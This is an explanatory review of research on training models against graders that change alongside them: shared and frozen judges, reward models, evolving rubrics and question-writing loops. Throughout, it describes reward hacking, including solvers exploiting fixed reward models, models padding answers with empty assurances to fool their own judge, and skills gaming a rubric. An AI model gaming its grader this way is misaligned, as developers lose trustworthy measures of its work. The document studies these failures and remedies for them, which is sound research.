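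The versions also differ in which weights the judge uses. A *frozen* judge uses only the base weights, while a *shared* judge also uses the current adapters, so it changes with every update. All four versions train the same adapters for 2,000 steps, and for a given type of judge, only the judge's weights differ. The frozen versions therefore amount to a partner swap that lasts the whole run, because the original judge always grades the current writer.

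Chen and Pan trained each version with five random seeds. They used three outside evaluators: GenEval, which tests whether pictures match 553 prompts; DPG-Bench, a similar benchmark; and a panel of three models that predict human preferences. The table shows how much each version's GenEval score changed from the initial 49.5, and how varied its pictures for one prompt were compared with the original model's.

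| Judge | Weights | GenEval change (points) | Variety (original = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| semantic | frozen | −7.6 | 0.91 |
| semantic | shared | −9.4 | 0.85 |
| denoising | frozen | −0.3 | 0.60 |
| denoising | shared | −0.2 | 0.56 |

The denoising versions lost much of their variety but almost nothing on GenEval, so training on a self-awarded score doesn't inevitably cause the losses seen in the semantic versions. This control is weaker than it looks, however, because the denoising versions had little opportunity to exploit their score. Training raised the shared denoising judge's score by only 0.2 in standardised units, compared with 3.79 for the shared semantic judge.

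The damage is easy to miss in any single picture. Three people compared pictures for 100 prompts without knowing which model had made which. With ties excluded, they judged the original model's picture the better match to the prompt 67.9% of the time against the frozen-judge version and 74.1% against the shared-judge version. They had no clear preference on rendering quality. The faults they reported were mostly wrong actions, positions or settings. In one of Chen and Pan's examples, a cat faces the viewer when it should be looking out of a window.

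### Searching a judge and rewriting it

Training against a frozen judge, or any other fixed grader, can only *search* for mistakes the grader already makes. If the judge is shared, training can also damage it, which Chen and Pan call *rewriting*.

Before training, they built a fixed probe to detect rewriting. It contains 300 prompts, each paired with one latent that satisfies the prompt and one that doesn't. The probe's *AUC* is the probability that the judge scores the good latent higher, so a perfect judge has an AUC of 1 and random guessing gives 0.5. The frozen judge's AUC stayed at 0.812 throughout. The shared judge's fell to a median of 0.630 across five runs, which ranged from 0.610 to 0.669, so its margin above chance shrank by more than half. The shared judge did worst on near misses, where the bad latent almost fits the prompt.

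Nothing in the training had rewarded the judge for getting worse. Chen and Pan used a *stop-gradient*, which makes the training algorithm treat each score as a fixed number. This deletes the "judge differently" part of the gradient given above. The remaining part still updates the adapters $\phi$, however:

$$\phi_{k+1} = \phi_k + \eta\,\nabla_\phi J,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The shared judge at step $k+1$ consists of the base weights plus $\phi_{k+1}$, so it changes as a by-product of teaching the model to draw. A stop-gradient therefore leaves two routes open. Training still searches for whatever the judge overrates, and each update rewrites a shared judge by accident. (Giving the judge its own weights closes the second route, unless developers then retrain that judge on purpose, as they do with many reward models.)

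How much of the harm comes from searching and how much from sharing weights depends on the measure. On GenEval, the frozen judge alone accounted for 7.6 of the 9.4 points lost, so most of the loss came from searching. On the preference panel, in a separate set of runs, the score fell by 0.58 with a frozen judge and by 1.19 with a shared one, so sharing the weights roughly doubled the loss.

Chen and Pan measure rewriting as the rise in the model's score minus the change in the panel's score. All five shared runs were higher on this measure than any of the five frozen runs, which would happen by chance once in 252 times if sharing made no difference. But a rewritten judge can inflate the model's score without any change in the pictures, so the measure is better evidence that rewriting occurs than of how much harm it does.

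### An unchanged judge goes out of date

A frozen judge can go *stale*, meaning that its rankings become less reliable as training changes the model's pictures. At several points in training, Chen and Pan had the frozen judge and the outside panel rank the model's current pictures. The correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, fell from 0.76 to 0.18. The judge's weights had not changed, but the pictures were now unlike those on which it had agreed with the panel.

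The fixed probe gave no warning of this. The frozen judge's AUC was 0.812 at the end, as at the beginning, because the probe contains the same old latents every time. A fixed probe can show that a judge has changed, but to find out whether the judge can still do its job, testers need fresh labels on the writer's current output. (Some of the fall in correlation may be a statistical effect. Once training has given nearly every picture a high score, the small differences that remain are harder to rank reliably.)

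An obvious remedy is to update the judge from time to time and freeze it again. Chen and Pan tried this over five rounds of 2,000 steps. Between rounds, they trained the judge on the model's current pictures, using the judge's own verdicts as labels. Agreement with the panel recovered a little after each refresh and then decayed. The peaks fell from 0.50 after the first refresh to 0.19 after the fourth.

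This failed because the judge was trained on its own labels. If a judge accepts a picture of a van for a prompt that asks for a truck, it will label that picture "match", and training on the label only reinforces the mistake. Refreshing made the judge more familiar with the new pictures but added no information about which ones were right.

### Locking the judge and adding a few outside scores

The repair has one part for each route. To stop rewriting, Chen and Pan let the judge change with the adapters for 250 steps, then save a copy and use that *locked judge* for the rest of the run. On their measure, this removes 89% of the effect of sharing. The 250-step warm-up is meant to let the judge follow the model's early changes, but its benefit looks small. The panel's score fell by 0.54 with the locked judge and by 0.58 with one frozen from the start, and the warm-up reduced the judge's AUC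 by 0.056.

Searching needs information from outside the model, so for a small share of the pictures, the system produces the full image and uses the panel's score instead of the model's own. This table shows the resulting change in the panel's score. Chen and Pan count any change above −0.17 as no real loss.

| Share of pictures scored by the panel | Locked judge | Shared judge |
|---|---|---|
| none | −0.54 | −1.19 |
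| 1 in 64 | −0.36 | −0.98 |
| 1 in 16 | −0.03 | −0.59 |
| 1 in 4 | +0.14 | −0.27 |

Outside scores on one picture in 16 were enough when the judge was locked. With a shared judge, even one in four was too few, because the outside scores had to make up for a judge that kept getting worse.

GenEval is the better test once the panel supplies rewards, because the panel is then no longer an outside evaluator. The complete method also adds two refinements to the locked judge and the panel. In one, the judge scores each latent at four levels of added noise and sums the scores, so a picture can't succeed by scoring well at only one level.

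The second is a *controller*, which decides where to use the outside scores. It runs the changing judge beside the locked one and tracks the gap between them. When the gap is unusually wide, in about a quarter of steps, the controller sends the panel the three pictures out of 12 that the changing judge rates highest relative to the locked judge. It uses the panel's scores to estimate a correction for the other nine.

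Chen and Pan repeated the main comparisons on a second generator, Show-o2. For reference, they also trained both generators with outside scores on every picture, from either the panel or Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a separate model used to check whether a picture matches its prompt.

| Source of reward | Pictures scored outside | GenEval, Scale-RAE | GenEval, Show-o2 | Seconds per step (Scale-RAE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
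| no training | – | 49.5 | 73.0 | – |
| locked judge | none | 44.9 | 69.4 | 2.51 |
| locked judge and panel | 1 in 16 | 54.4 | 75.5 | 2.64 |
| complete method | 1 in 16 | 60.2 | 79.2 | 2.91 |
| panel | all | 51.5 | 74.3 | 7.43 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | all | 56.0 | 76.8 | 10.38 |

Locking the judge without outside scores left both generators worse than before training. Adding the panel's scores for one picture in 16 turned this loss into a gain, and the complete method beat training with a separate judge that scored every picture. In that last comparison, human raters also said the complete method's pictures matched the prompt better in 61.1% of decided judgments.

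The panel helped less when it scored everything. The panel's own score then rose by 1.39, compared with 0.34 under the complete method, but GenEval reached only 51.5. So the panel is also a proxy that training can over-optimize, and using it sparingly seems to have protected against this.

On Scale-RAE, scoring at several noise levels added 4.1 of the 5.8 points gained from the refinements, and the controller added the other 1.7. The controller matters more when outside scores are scarcer. When only one picture in 64 had an outside score, it raised GenEval from 50.1 to 53.5. All the runs that scored at several noise levels also used outside scores, so they don't show whether this scoring resists exploitation by itself.

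Chen and Pan also tried the more common penalty for drifting away from the original model, at seven strengths with five runs each. None of the 35 runs matched the repaired version's gain in self-awarded score without lowering the panel's score. Weak penalties allowed the exploitation, and strong ones prevented most learning. This is probably because the bad pictures are ordinary output for the original model. By its own likelihood estimates, they fall within the range that covers 95% of what it normally draws.

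The comparison isn't quite fair to the penalty, because all 35 runs used a shared judge while the repaired version used a locked one. Outside scores on one picture in 16 also failed with a shared judge (see the first table in this subsection). Combining the penalty with a locked judge might work better than the penalty alone.

### The same two routes in language models

*Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison on Llama-3.1-8B, which was trained on its own verdicts about whether its answers were safe. These verdicts initially agreed with GPT-5's 84.8% of the time. The researchers flipped some of the labels to reduce the agreement to 72.1% and gave two runs the same first update. After that, the Llama judge kept changing in one run and stayed frozen in the other. By the third round, the share of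 good answers had fallen by a further 12.8 percentage points with the changing judge and 0.1 points with the frozen one. When the researchers cut the initial agreement to 17.0%, the further falls were 48.8 and 6.0 points, respectively.

Rewriting accounted for far more of the damage here than in the image generators, at least after the first update. But shared weights can also carry improvements from one role to the other. With the original labels, the changing judge's agreement with GPT-5 rose from 84.8% to 91.1% over the three rounds, and the answers improved too. Sharing weights seems to amplify whatever the training signal contains, so its effect depends on how good the judge is at the start.

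Zhu and colleagues also propose a softer alternative to locking. They take 16 sample answers and calculate which changes in the weights would alter the judge's verdicts on them. If the columns of $Q$ span those directions, each update $g$ becomes

$$\hat g = g - \alpha\,QQ^{\top} g,$$

and with $\alpha = 0.5$ this removes half of the part that would move the judge. In ordinary training on its own verdicts, the smaller Llama-3.2-3B fell from 88.6% good answers to 45.4%, but with this filter it ended at 84.4%. Three stronger models, which improved without the filter, finished only 0.2 to 0.3 points lower with it. The method acts on rewriting, so a model could still search for answers that the judge overrates.

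*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) describes a four-billion-parameter model trained on its own verdicts about school mathematics problems. The share of answers it passed rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. In a control run, the same training rewarded exact matches with the right answer instead, and the judge's pass rate hardly moved.

The gap shrank to around 10 points when the model could reason before answering, which made far more of its answers correct to begin with. It was also smaller for Llama-3.1-8B, a stricter judge that passed 13% of its own wrong answers before training, compared with 65% for the first model. Developers can measure this rate in advance on a set of labelled answers to get some idea of how much the model could exploit its own grading.

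Similar training can appear to work for a long time before it fails. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) rewarded a model according to the probability it gave to "Yes" when asked whether its own answer was correct. On the same kind of mathematics problems, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly matching a model trained on the true answers. Results were much the same whether the judge was frozen or changing. When training continued well past that point, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, because the model had begun to pad its solutions with empty assurances that the answer must be right. Averaging the verdicts of four different models didn't prevent the collapse, because the same assurances worked on most of them.

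Showing the judge the true answer for 1% of the prompts did largely prevent this, and accuracy stayed stable when the judge saw the true answer for 10%. So few true answers may have been enough because the reward is the logarithm of the probability of "Yes", which is about −0.01 when the judge is 99% sure that an answer is correct and about −6.9 when it is 0.1% sure. A wrong answer that the judge recognises can therefore lower the model's reward far more than making the judge slightly surer of another answer raises it. Rentschler and Roberts could take the true answers from the dataset, but for open-ended tasks developers would have to get them from people or from another model.

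## Solvers trained alongside the rubric or reward model that scores them

Giving a judge its own weights stops the accidental rewriting that Chen and Pan found, but a judge that never changes goes out of date. As the solver improves, more of its remaining faults are ones the judge can't detect. *DecoEvo* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical rubric, or list of scoring criteria, that covers accuracy and clarity but not warnings about when a treatment is unsafe. Once all the answers are accurate and clear, they score about the same with or without the warning. In the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026), the doctoral student Alex Iacob compares a fixed test to a ceiling, because an agent can't improve beyond what the test can measure.

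Some developers update the grader while training the solver. The grader then needs its own objective, and a badly chosen one can produce a worse solver than a fixed grader would.

### A reward model that trains with the solver

A *reward model* is a neural network that has learned to score answers. In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained one alongside Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model that solves mathematics problems. Their reward model reads the question, a reference answer and the solver's attempt, and estimates how likely the attempt is to be correct. Before the solver's training began, the reward model was 89.42% accurate on VerifyBench, a benchmark of labelled answers.

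Despite that accuracy, the solver still exploited the reward model when it was kept fixed. Around step 120, the training reward jumped towards 1.0, while accuracy on the problem set MATH500 fell from 58% to below 52%. The decline seems to have continued, since the run's final reported accuracy was 29.7%. When Hong and colleagues updated the reward model along with the solver, the training reward stayed around 0.5 and MATH500 accuracy ended at 58.05%.

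Each step of Cooper has two stages. The solver first writes 16 answers to each question and trains on the reward model's scores for them. The reward model then learns from a pair of answers to the same question, a correct one $o^+$ and an incorrect one $o^-$, by reducing the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(R(o^+) - R(o^-)\big),$$

where $R$ is the reward model's score and $\sigma$ converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the correct answer scores well above the incorrect one. Leniency doesn't help, because a reward model that gave every answer the same high score would have a loss of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ on every pair, no better than guessing.

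The correct answer in each pair is one of the solver's current attempts that Math-Verify, a rule-based program, has matched to the reference answer. Math-Verify is strict about format. In a test on 1,098 labelled answers, it accepted 345 of the 549 correct ones (63%) and 15 of the 549 incorrect ones. So 96% of the answers it accepted were correct. If it were used as the grader, the solver would get no reward for many correct answers in unusual formats, but it can still choose positive examples, because only the answers it accepts need to be correct.

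An assistant model produces the incorrect answer by rewriting the correct one to reach a wrong result. Cooper keeps the rewrite only if Math-Verify rejects it. Math-Verify's rejections are less reliable than its acceptances, since 204 of the 738 answers it rejected in the test were correct. Such errors should be rarer here because the assistant is instructed to make the answer wrong, but Hong and colleagues don't report how often they occur.

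The updated reward model's accuracy on VerifyBench stayed around 89.7% throughout training. This was hardly better than the fixed model's accuracy, yet the solver exploited only the fixed model. That is probably because the updates corrected the reward model's scores on the solver's latest answers, which VerifyBench doesn't contain. A fixed probe failed to detect the decline of Chen and Pan's frozen judge for the same reason.

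Hong and colleagues conclude that updating a reward model is an effective way to combat reward hacking. But their updates also brought in new information from Math-Verify at every step, and they report no run that updates the reward model without it. Math-Verify did almost as well when it graded the solver directly. The solver averaged 57.48% over five mathematics benchmarks with Math-Verify as the grader, compared with 58.02% under Cooper. (With the fixed reward model, the solver's five scores average 29.2%, although the paper gives 38.91%.) With a Llama model as the solver, the averages were 42.19% with Math-Verify and 42.69% under Cooper.

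A lead of half a point could easily be luck. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (Ren, 2026) tested seven methods that improve agents by rewriting their prompts, skills or memories, and found that typical margins of a few points were smaller than the difference between two runs of the same method. Cooper trains weights instead, but the same caution applies. Cooper provides good evidence that a learned grader needs fresh labels, but much weaker evidence that a changing grader beats a reliable fixed one.

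### How a rubric gets easier

Cooper needs a reference answer for every question, which a medical consultation or a short story doesn't have. For such tasks, a language model can write a rubric for each question. If criterion $i$ is worth $w_i$ points and a judge decides that an answer meets it to degree $e_i$, between 0 and 1, the answer's score is

$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i e_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

Suppose a medical answer is accurate and clear but lacks the safety warning. Under a rubric that weights accuracy, clarity and the safety warning equally, it scores 2/3. If a new rubric replaces the warning with a polite tone, the same answer can score 3/3. Developers who keep whichever rubric gives the solver the higher score will keep the second one.

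Chen and colleagues call this *score-coupled co-adaptation*. They tested it with a system in which the solver and the rubric writer are both language models whose weights stay fixed. Each model follows a *skill*, a document of instructions that another call to the same model rewrites. The table compares four ways of running this system. The scores are averages over five benchmarks in medicine, writing and research questions. Answers were graded with each benchmark's own *gold rubrics*, which the system never saw while it was improving the skills.

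| Solver's skill | Rubric writer's skill | GPT-4o | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 61.2 | 59.1 | 62.0 |
| improved | fixed | 61.7 | 60.4 | 63.2 |
| improved | selected by the solver's score | 60.2 | 59.6 | 62.2 |
| improved | selected by audits (DecoEvo) | 64.8 | 62.1 | 65.0 |

The second row is the method from *SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues), which treats a skill document as the trainable part of a frozen agent. Selecting rubrics by the solver's score did worse than SkillOpt in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark, and worse than no optimisation in seven.

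The proposed changes to the rubric writer's skill came from the same audits that DecoEvo uses to find weaknesses in the rubrics, so each was an attempt to improve them. The only fault was in the acceptance rule, which undid the benefit by keeping the changes that raised the solver's score. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, the solver's score under the gold rubrics peaked and then declined, while its score under the system's own rubrics was still 89.1 at the end.

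The rubrics also became less complete. With GPT-4o on HealthBench, the fixed rubric writer covered 37.8% of the gold criteria, and the writer selected by the solver's score covered 32.1%. This drop in coverage is better evidence for the mechanism than the fall in the solver's scores, which could have had other causes.

### Selecting rubrics by what they cover and distinguish

DecoEvo gives the two skills separate objectives. The solver's skill still has to raise the rubric score, but the system compares its old and new versions on the same questions and stored rubrics, so a higher score can't come from an easier rubric. The rubric writer's skill has to do better in two audits, neither of which rewards a higher average score for the solver.

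In the *structural audit*, an auditor checks a rubric for missing requirements. It receives the question, the rubric and a description of what rubrics for this kind of task should cover, but no answers or scores. The researchers wrote the description from public information before the run.

The *near-tie audit* looks for differences that the rubric misses. The solver writes several answers to a question, and the system picks pairs that received nearly the same score. The auditor first decides which answer is better without seeing the rubric or the scores, and only then reads the rubric and explains what it failed to capture. For a pair in which the auditor preferred $r^+$ to $r^-$, a new rubric passes if

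$$S(r^+) - S(r^-) \ge \gamma,$$

where $\gamma$ is a small positive margin. A rubric that gives both answers full marks has a difference of zero and fails. The system accepts a new skill for the rubric writer if it clearly improves at least one audit and doesn't make the other much worse, on questions that the model rewriting the skill has not seen.

The rubric writer still adapts to the solver, because the near-tie pairs come from the solver's current answers, but it gains nothing by making the solver's job easier. DecoEvo beat SkillOpt in all 15 combinations, with average relative gains of 5.0%, 2.9% and 2.8% for the three models, or 1.7 to 3.1 points. Ren's warning about small margins applies less here, because each result averages five runs and the standard deviation of DecoEvo's overall averages was only 0.1 to 0.2 points.

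Chen and colleagues then removed one part of the method at a time and measured the effect on HealthBench.

| Version | GPT-4o | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| full DecoEvo | 45.3 | 41.5 | 45.2 |
| auditor sees the rubric before choosing | 44.0 | 40.5 | 44.0 |
| pairs need not be near-ties | 43.8 | 40.3 | 43.8 |
| no structural audit | 43.6 | 40.2 | 43.7 |
| findings not merged into general rules | 43.5 | 40.1 | 43.6 |
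| no near-tie audit | 43.2 | 39.8 | 43.3 |
| new skills accepted without a check | 42.4 | 39.1 | 42.5 |
| SkillOpt (fixed rubric writer) | 41.7 | 39.9 | 43.0 |

The check on unseen questions mattered most. Without it, both Qwen models did worse with a changing rubric writer than with a fixed one. Ren, by contrast, found that selection was no better than random at telling helpful changes from harmful ones. DecoEvo's check may work better because it tests each new skill on the distinctions that earlier rubrics missed, instead of relying on a noisy overall score.

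Some of the benefit did not depend on changing the rubrics. When Chen and colleagues sent the audit findings directly to the model that rewrites the solver's skill and left the rubric writer unchanged, the scores for the three models were 43.7, 40.7 and 44.1. This achieved at least half of DecoEvo's gain over SkillOpt for each model. Giving SkillOpt a similar amount of compute added only 0.4 to 0.6 points.

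### Ten references and a collection of defect detectors

*Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Double Ratchet, a system for tasks that initially have no reliable metric. It builds a metric from small detectors, each of which checks for one kind of flaw. For a business report, one detector might flag figures without a source and another might flag sections that repeat each other. An evolutionary search creates, revises and retires detectors, while a second loop uses the current metric to improve the agent's skills.

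The skill loop especially needs an accurate metric, because a system that uses a faulty one to decide which skills to keep could easily discard the useful ones. *Ratchet* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), which describes an earlier version of the loop, cites an evaluation in which skills written by language models gave no benefit over having no skills, while skills curated by people added 16.2 percentage points. It concludes that managing skills is the hard part, not writing them.

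Double Ratchet's metric must agree with an anchor of ten reference items. Ten items are enough to reject a useless metric but too few to tell a good one from a mediocre one. If each item is scored as agree or disagree, a metric that is right 80% of the time will match all ten with probability $0.8^{10} \approx 0.11$, so a search through 100 such metrics would find about 11 that match all ten. To help compensate, the search also favours metrics whose detectors reach a consensus on unlabelled outputs, and the system audits the result against a second anchor that the search never reads.

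Zhang and colleagues measured success by how much of the possible improvement the system kept. Let $U_0$ be the agent's score on held-out tasks before training, $U_{\text{ref}}$ its score after the skill loop has trained against the true answers, and $U$ its score after training against the evolved metric. The share retained is

$$\frac{U - U_0}{U_{\text{ref}} - U_0}.$$

If training on the true answers would raise the score from 50 to 60 and training on the evolved metric raises it to 58.8, the evolved metric gives 88% of the improvement from training on the true answers. This share ranged from 88% to 110% across writing short programs, company database queries and reports. Where there were no true answers, the comparison used the best available rubric. The share can exceed 100% if the reference grader is imperfect, or by chance, especially when training on the true answers or best rubric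 improves the score only slightly.

When Zhang and colleagues removed the protections around the anchor, the metric collapsed into a "vacuous detector", which gives no useful information about the output. Removing the process that creates and retires detectors did not cause this collapse. Consensus may be part of the reason, since detectors that never find a fault agree perfectly with one another. The ten references prevent this as long as some of them have faults.

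The system needed protection beyond the anchor. On the report-writing task, the evolved skills came to game the rubric, and a judge outside the loop detected this. Adding one detector fixed the problem. A task-aware judge then preferred the evolved reports to those from before training in 77% of the pairs where it had a preference. This is encouraging evidence that an outside audit can lead to a simple repair, but it is a single episode, and the audit could catch only exploits that the outside judge could recognise.

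### Where the trusted information enters

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a fourth system, which uses a much larger anchor. The system improves agents that write scientific papers together with agents that review them, by editing the code of both. In each training period, or epoch, one frozen reviewer scores every writer while challengers compete to replace it. A challenger succeeds only if it predicts accept-or-reject decisions on a fixed set of papers better than the current reviewer does. When one does, the system deletes every score that depended on the old reviewer, so a writer can't keep an advantage that came from that reviewer's mistakes.

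| System | What a change to the grader must improve | Trusted information |
|---|---|---|
| Cooper | scoring a correct answer above an incorrect one | a reference answer to every question and a rule-based checker |
| DecoEvo | coverage and near-tie audits | a description of each kind of task |
| Double Ratchet | agreement with the anchor | ten reference items, a held-out anchor and outside judges |
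| Red Queen Gödel Machine | accuracy on past decisions | a fixed dataset of decisions |

Cooper depends at every step on the most trusted information, the reference answers. It turns them into training examples for the reward model, and these examples stay relevant as the solver changes because they include its latest attempts.

DecoEvo uses no labelled answers or human preferences. Its task descriptions alone help little, since adding them to SkillOpt's fixed rubric writer raised HealthBench scores by only 0.4 to 0.7 points. Most of the information comes from the auditor's comparisons, so DecoEvo depends on the model being better at comparing two answers than at writing a complete rubric. That seems plausible for GPT-4o on medical questions, but the assumption would be hard to rely on where the model can't tell which answer is better.

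Double Ratchet needs very few labels because it uses them mainly to rule out bad metrics. Choosing between two reviewers of similar quality takes more. Iacob and colleagues show that if each reviewer's measured accuracy is within $\eta$ of its true accuracy $Q$, then

$$Q(\text{new}) \ge Q(\text{old}) - 2\eta.$$

If each measurement can be off by 2 points, a replacement that looks better could be up to 4 points worse. For a reviewer that is right 80% of the time, the standard error of its measured accuracy is about 13 points with ten labels and 1.3 points with 1,000. So developers need more labels to find small improvements than to prevent collapse.

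### Errors that both sides share

None of the four systems rewards the grader for leniency. A solver and grader could still settle into a subtler error if they favour the same kinds of answer. In DecoEvo, one frozen model plays every role. Suppose that model favours firm conclusions, even when the evidence is uncertain. The auditor will choose the firmer answer in a near-tie, the rubric writer will add a criterion for firmness, and the solver will learn to meet it. The near-tie audit will then show an improvement, because the rubric now separates answers it used to score almost equally. Wang and colleagues expect co-adaptation to stabilise this kind of blind spot.

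DecoEvo's results rule out a large error of this sort, at least on the benchmarks tested, because scores under the gold rubrics rose in every case. A smaller error is still possible. With GPT-4o on HealthBench, about 64% of the criteria in DecoEvo's rubrics matched a gold criterion. The other 36% may include both useful criteria missing from the gold rubrics and criteria that reflect the model's own preferences, and the overlap figures don't show how many are of each kind.

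The Red Queen Gödel Machine gives more direct evidence. Some of its reviewers were more lenient towards machine-written papers than human-written ones, even though they had been selected for accuracy on past decisions. Iacob and colleagues corrected this with an *adversarial pool*. Whenever a new reviewer took over, they added the machine-written papers its predecessor had accepted to the pool, and later reviewers earned credit for rejecting them. This produced a reviewer that was equally strict with both kinds of paper.

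This shows that a shared preference can persist when the anchor doesn't test for it. It doesn't prove that co-adaptation created the leniency, which may have been there before the agents began adapting to each other. The remedy is also risky, because some papers in the pool may have deserved acceptance, though reviewers must still do well on the labelled papers, which should discourage them from rejecting everything. A separate panel accepted 40.5% of papers by writers trained with these reviewers, compared with 21.8% for the baseline, but the panel also consisted of AI judges and might share the preference.

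Without outside information, a model's revisions can drift towards what it would have written anyway. *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (Chen, 2026) reports an experiment in which models repeatedly rewrote skills written by human experts, without seeing any tasks or results. After 30 rounds, agents using the rewritten skills scored 15 points lower on average on the SkillsBench benchmark. The rewrites first lost the knowledge that the model would not have produced by itself. The experiment did not involve rubrics, but if rubrics drift in the same way, the unusual criteria that only an expert would think of are most at risk.

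A solver and a rubric writer trained together can also improve by outside measures without outside labels. *Self-Evolving Language Models through Co-evolved Discriminative Rubrics* trains the two in alternation, using only comparisons between the solver's current and earlier answers. The solver averaged 69.5 on twelve benchmarks of reasoning, code, knowledge and instruction following, compared with 66.7 when GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics. The paper's explanation is that the trained rubrics contain the solution in a form that is easy to check. That works less well on questions without a definite solution, where tastes shared by the solver and the rubric writer do the most harm.

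Wang and colleagues describe work by Wolf and colleagues in which repeatedly retraining a reward model on new human feedback slowed exploitation of the model, but each round helped less than the one before.

The most direct way to look for a shared error is to test the grader separately from the solver, using a different model or human judgments. *SkillCoach* (2026) does this for rubrics that assess how well agents use their skills. Human annotators wrote a reference for each of 50 held-out tasks, listing the right skills, the key steps and their order. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had not written the rubrics, compared the original and evolved versions against these references without considering whether any solver had passed. The evolved rubrics were better on all four measures. *DUET* (2026), which improves a spreadsheet agent and its grader together, instead instructs the model that revises the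 grader to open the finished workbooks and check the grader's reports against them. This can expose a grader that has misread a file, but not faults that both the grader and the revising model overlook.

A partner swap could test DecoEvo's auditor in the same way. Experimenters could have a model from another developer repeat the near-tie comparisons and see how often it agrees with the original choices. Frequent disagreement on the pairs that led to new criteria would suggest that the system had been writing one model's preferences into its rubrics. Chen and colleagues recommend studies that use different models for different roles, but all their experiments use one model throughout.

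## Question writers and solvers that train each other

The systems covered so far took the solver's tasks from a fixed set. A second learner can write the tasks instead, so developers don't have to collect them and the tasks' difficulty can rise as the solver improves. But the solver may then learn only what this *questioner* asks, and the questions can get worse without lowering either learner's score.

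### A loop without an answer key

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) begins with two copies of one language model and no training data. One copy, the questioner, writes mathematics problems, and the other, the solver, answers them. They train in turns, each frozen while the other learns.

To score a question, the system collects ten answers from the solver and finds the most common one. If $s$ is the share of answers that match it, the questioner earns

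$$1 - 2\left|s - \tfrac12\right|$$

minus a penalty for repetition. This reward is highest when half the answers agree and zero when they all do. The idea is that a question that splits the solver's answers lies at the edge of its ability.

The updated questioner then writes new questions for the solver. The system treats the most common answer to each as correct, and the solver earns a point whenever its answer matches. A filter keeps only questions on which between three and seven of the ten answers agree.

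No person, program or reference solution checks the answers. Both rewards depend only on how much the solver's answers agree with each other. Suppose the solver gives the right answer to a question 60% of the time and the same wrong answer 40% of the time. Training on the majority answer pushes the right answer's share towards 100%. If the percentages are reversed, the same training pushes that share towards zero, and the solver's reward still rises. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (Deng, Wang and Wang, 2026) analyses an idealised loop of this kind. Its guarantee covers improvement from the accuracy of a single answer towards that of the starting model's majority vote, but not finding answers that the starting model couldn't produce.

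R-Zero raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score across seven mathematics benchmarks from 42.6 to 49.1 over three rounds, but the score fell to 46.5 in the fourth. A model with 0.6 billion parameters peaked after one round, and Huang and colleagues found that larger models began to decline later. Meanwhile, the accuracy of the majority answers fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third, according to VentureBeat's *Forget data labeling*.

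### Questions that have no answer

In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for ten rounds to find out why it declines. They sampled 200 questions from each of the first five rounds and had a stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol, judge whether each was valid, meaning clear, consistent and solvable. The valid share fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. In a larger collection from the same five rounds, the most common faults were contradictory conditions, problems with no solution and ambiguity.

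R-Zero's filter made this worse. Only 27.64% of the round-five questions that passed it were valid, compared with 39.5% before filtering, which implies that an invalid question was about 1.7 times as likely to pass as a valid one. Huang and colleagues had expected the filter to remove bad questions, since very low agreement among answers often means that a question is ambiguous. Invalid questions probably passed more often because, when a question lacks a condition, different attempts fill the gap in different ways and the answers split. Both the questioner's reward and the filter favour questions with split answers.

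To test whether invalid questions harm the solver, Li, Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on two versions of a set of 1,273 questions. Both versions contained the same 766 valid questions, while the other 507 were invalid in one version and repaired by GPT-5.6-Sol in the other. The model trained on the repaired set averaged 49.91 on the mathematics benchmarks, and the model trained on the original set averaged 46.54. The untrained model scored 46.17 in this evaluation, so the invalid questions removed about nine tenths of the gain. The repairs may also have made some questions easier or more instructive, although GPT-5.6-Sol was told to change the difficulty as little as possible.

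Invalid questions only partly explain the later collapse. The original set left the solver's score about where it started, whereas ten rounds of R-Zero lowered it to 34.60, 11.57 points below the base model. By round ten, the share of valid questions had recovered to 49.0%, but the majority answer was right for only 2.06% of them, so the solver was learning wrong answers even to valid questions. Invalid questions and wrong majority answers probably reinforce each other, because a solver trained on answers to unanswerable questions may vote less reliably in the next round.

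The questioner is rewarded when the solver's answers differ from each other, and the solver is rewarded when they agree, so this isn't collusion. The two learners fail together because neither reward depends on whether the answers are correct.

### The same exercise in different words

R-Zero's repetition penalty groups the questions in a batch by how much wording they share. Each question's penalty is the fraction of the batch that falls in its group. Li, Huang and colleagues sampled 200 of the solver's training questions from round five and had GPT-5.6-Sol sort them into types by the underlying exercise. The three most common types made up 59.5% of the sample, and R-Zero's method had split the largest type into 22 groups. If a type makes up 30% of a batch and splits evenly into 22 groups, the penalty on each question drops from 0.30 to about 0.014.

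In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) call this a "diversity illusion". They found that the repetition penalty fell during training while actual repetition rose, both within rounds and between them. The penalty misses repetition within a round because it compares wording, so it counts a puzzle about chickens and rabbits as different from the same puzzle about cars and wheels. It misses repetition between rounds because it covers only the current batch, so the questioner can repeat questions from the previous round without penalty.

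Simple measures of diversity can also mislead researchers. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, tracked the variety of word pairs in R-Zero's questions. This measure fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 steps and then rose again. The recovery coincided with a steep increase in question length, and longer texts contain more distinct word pairs whatever their content.

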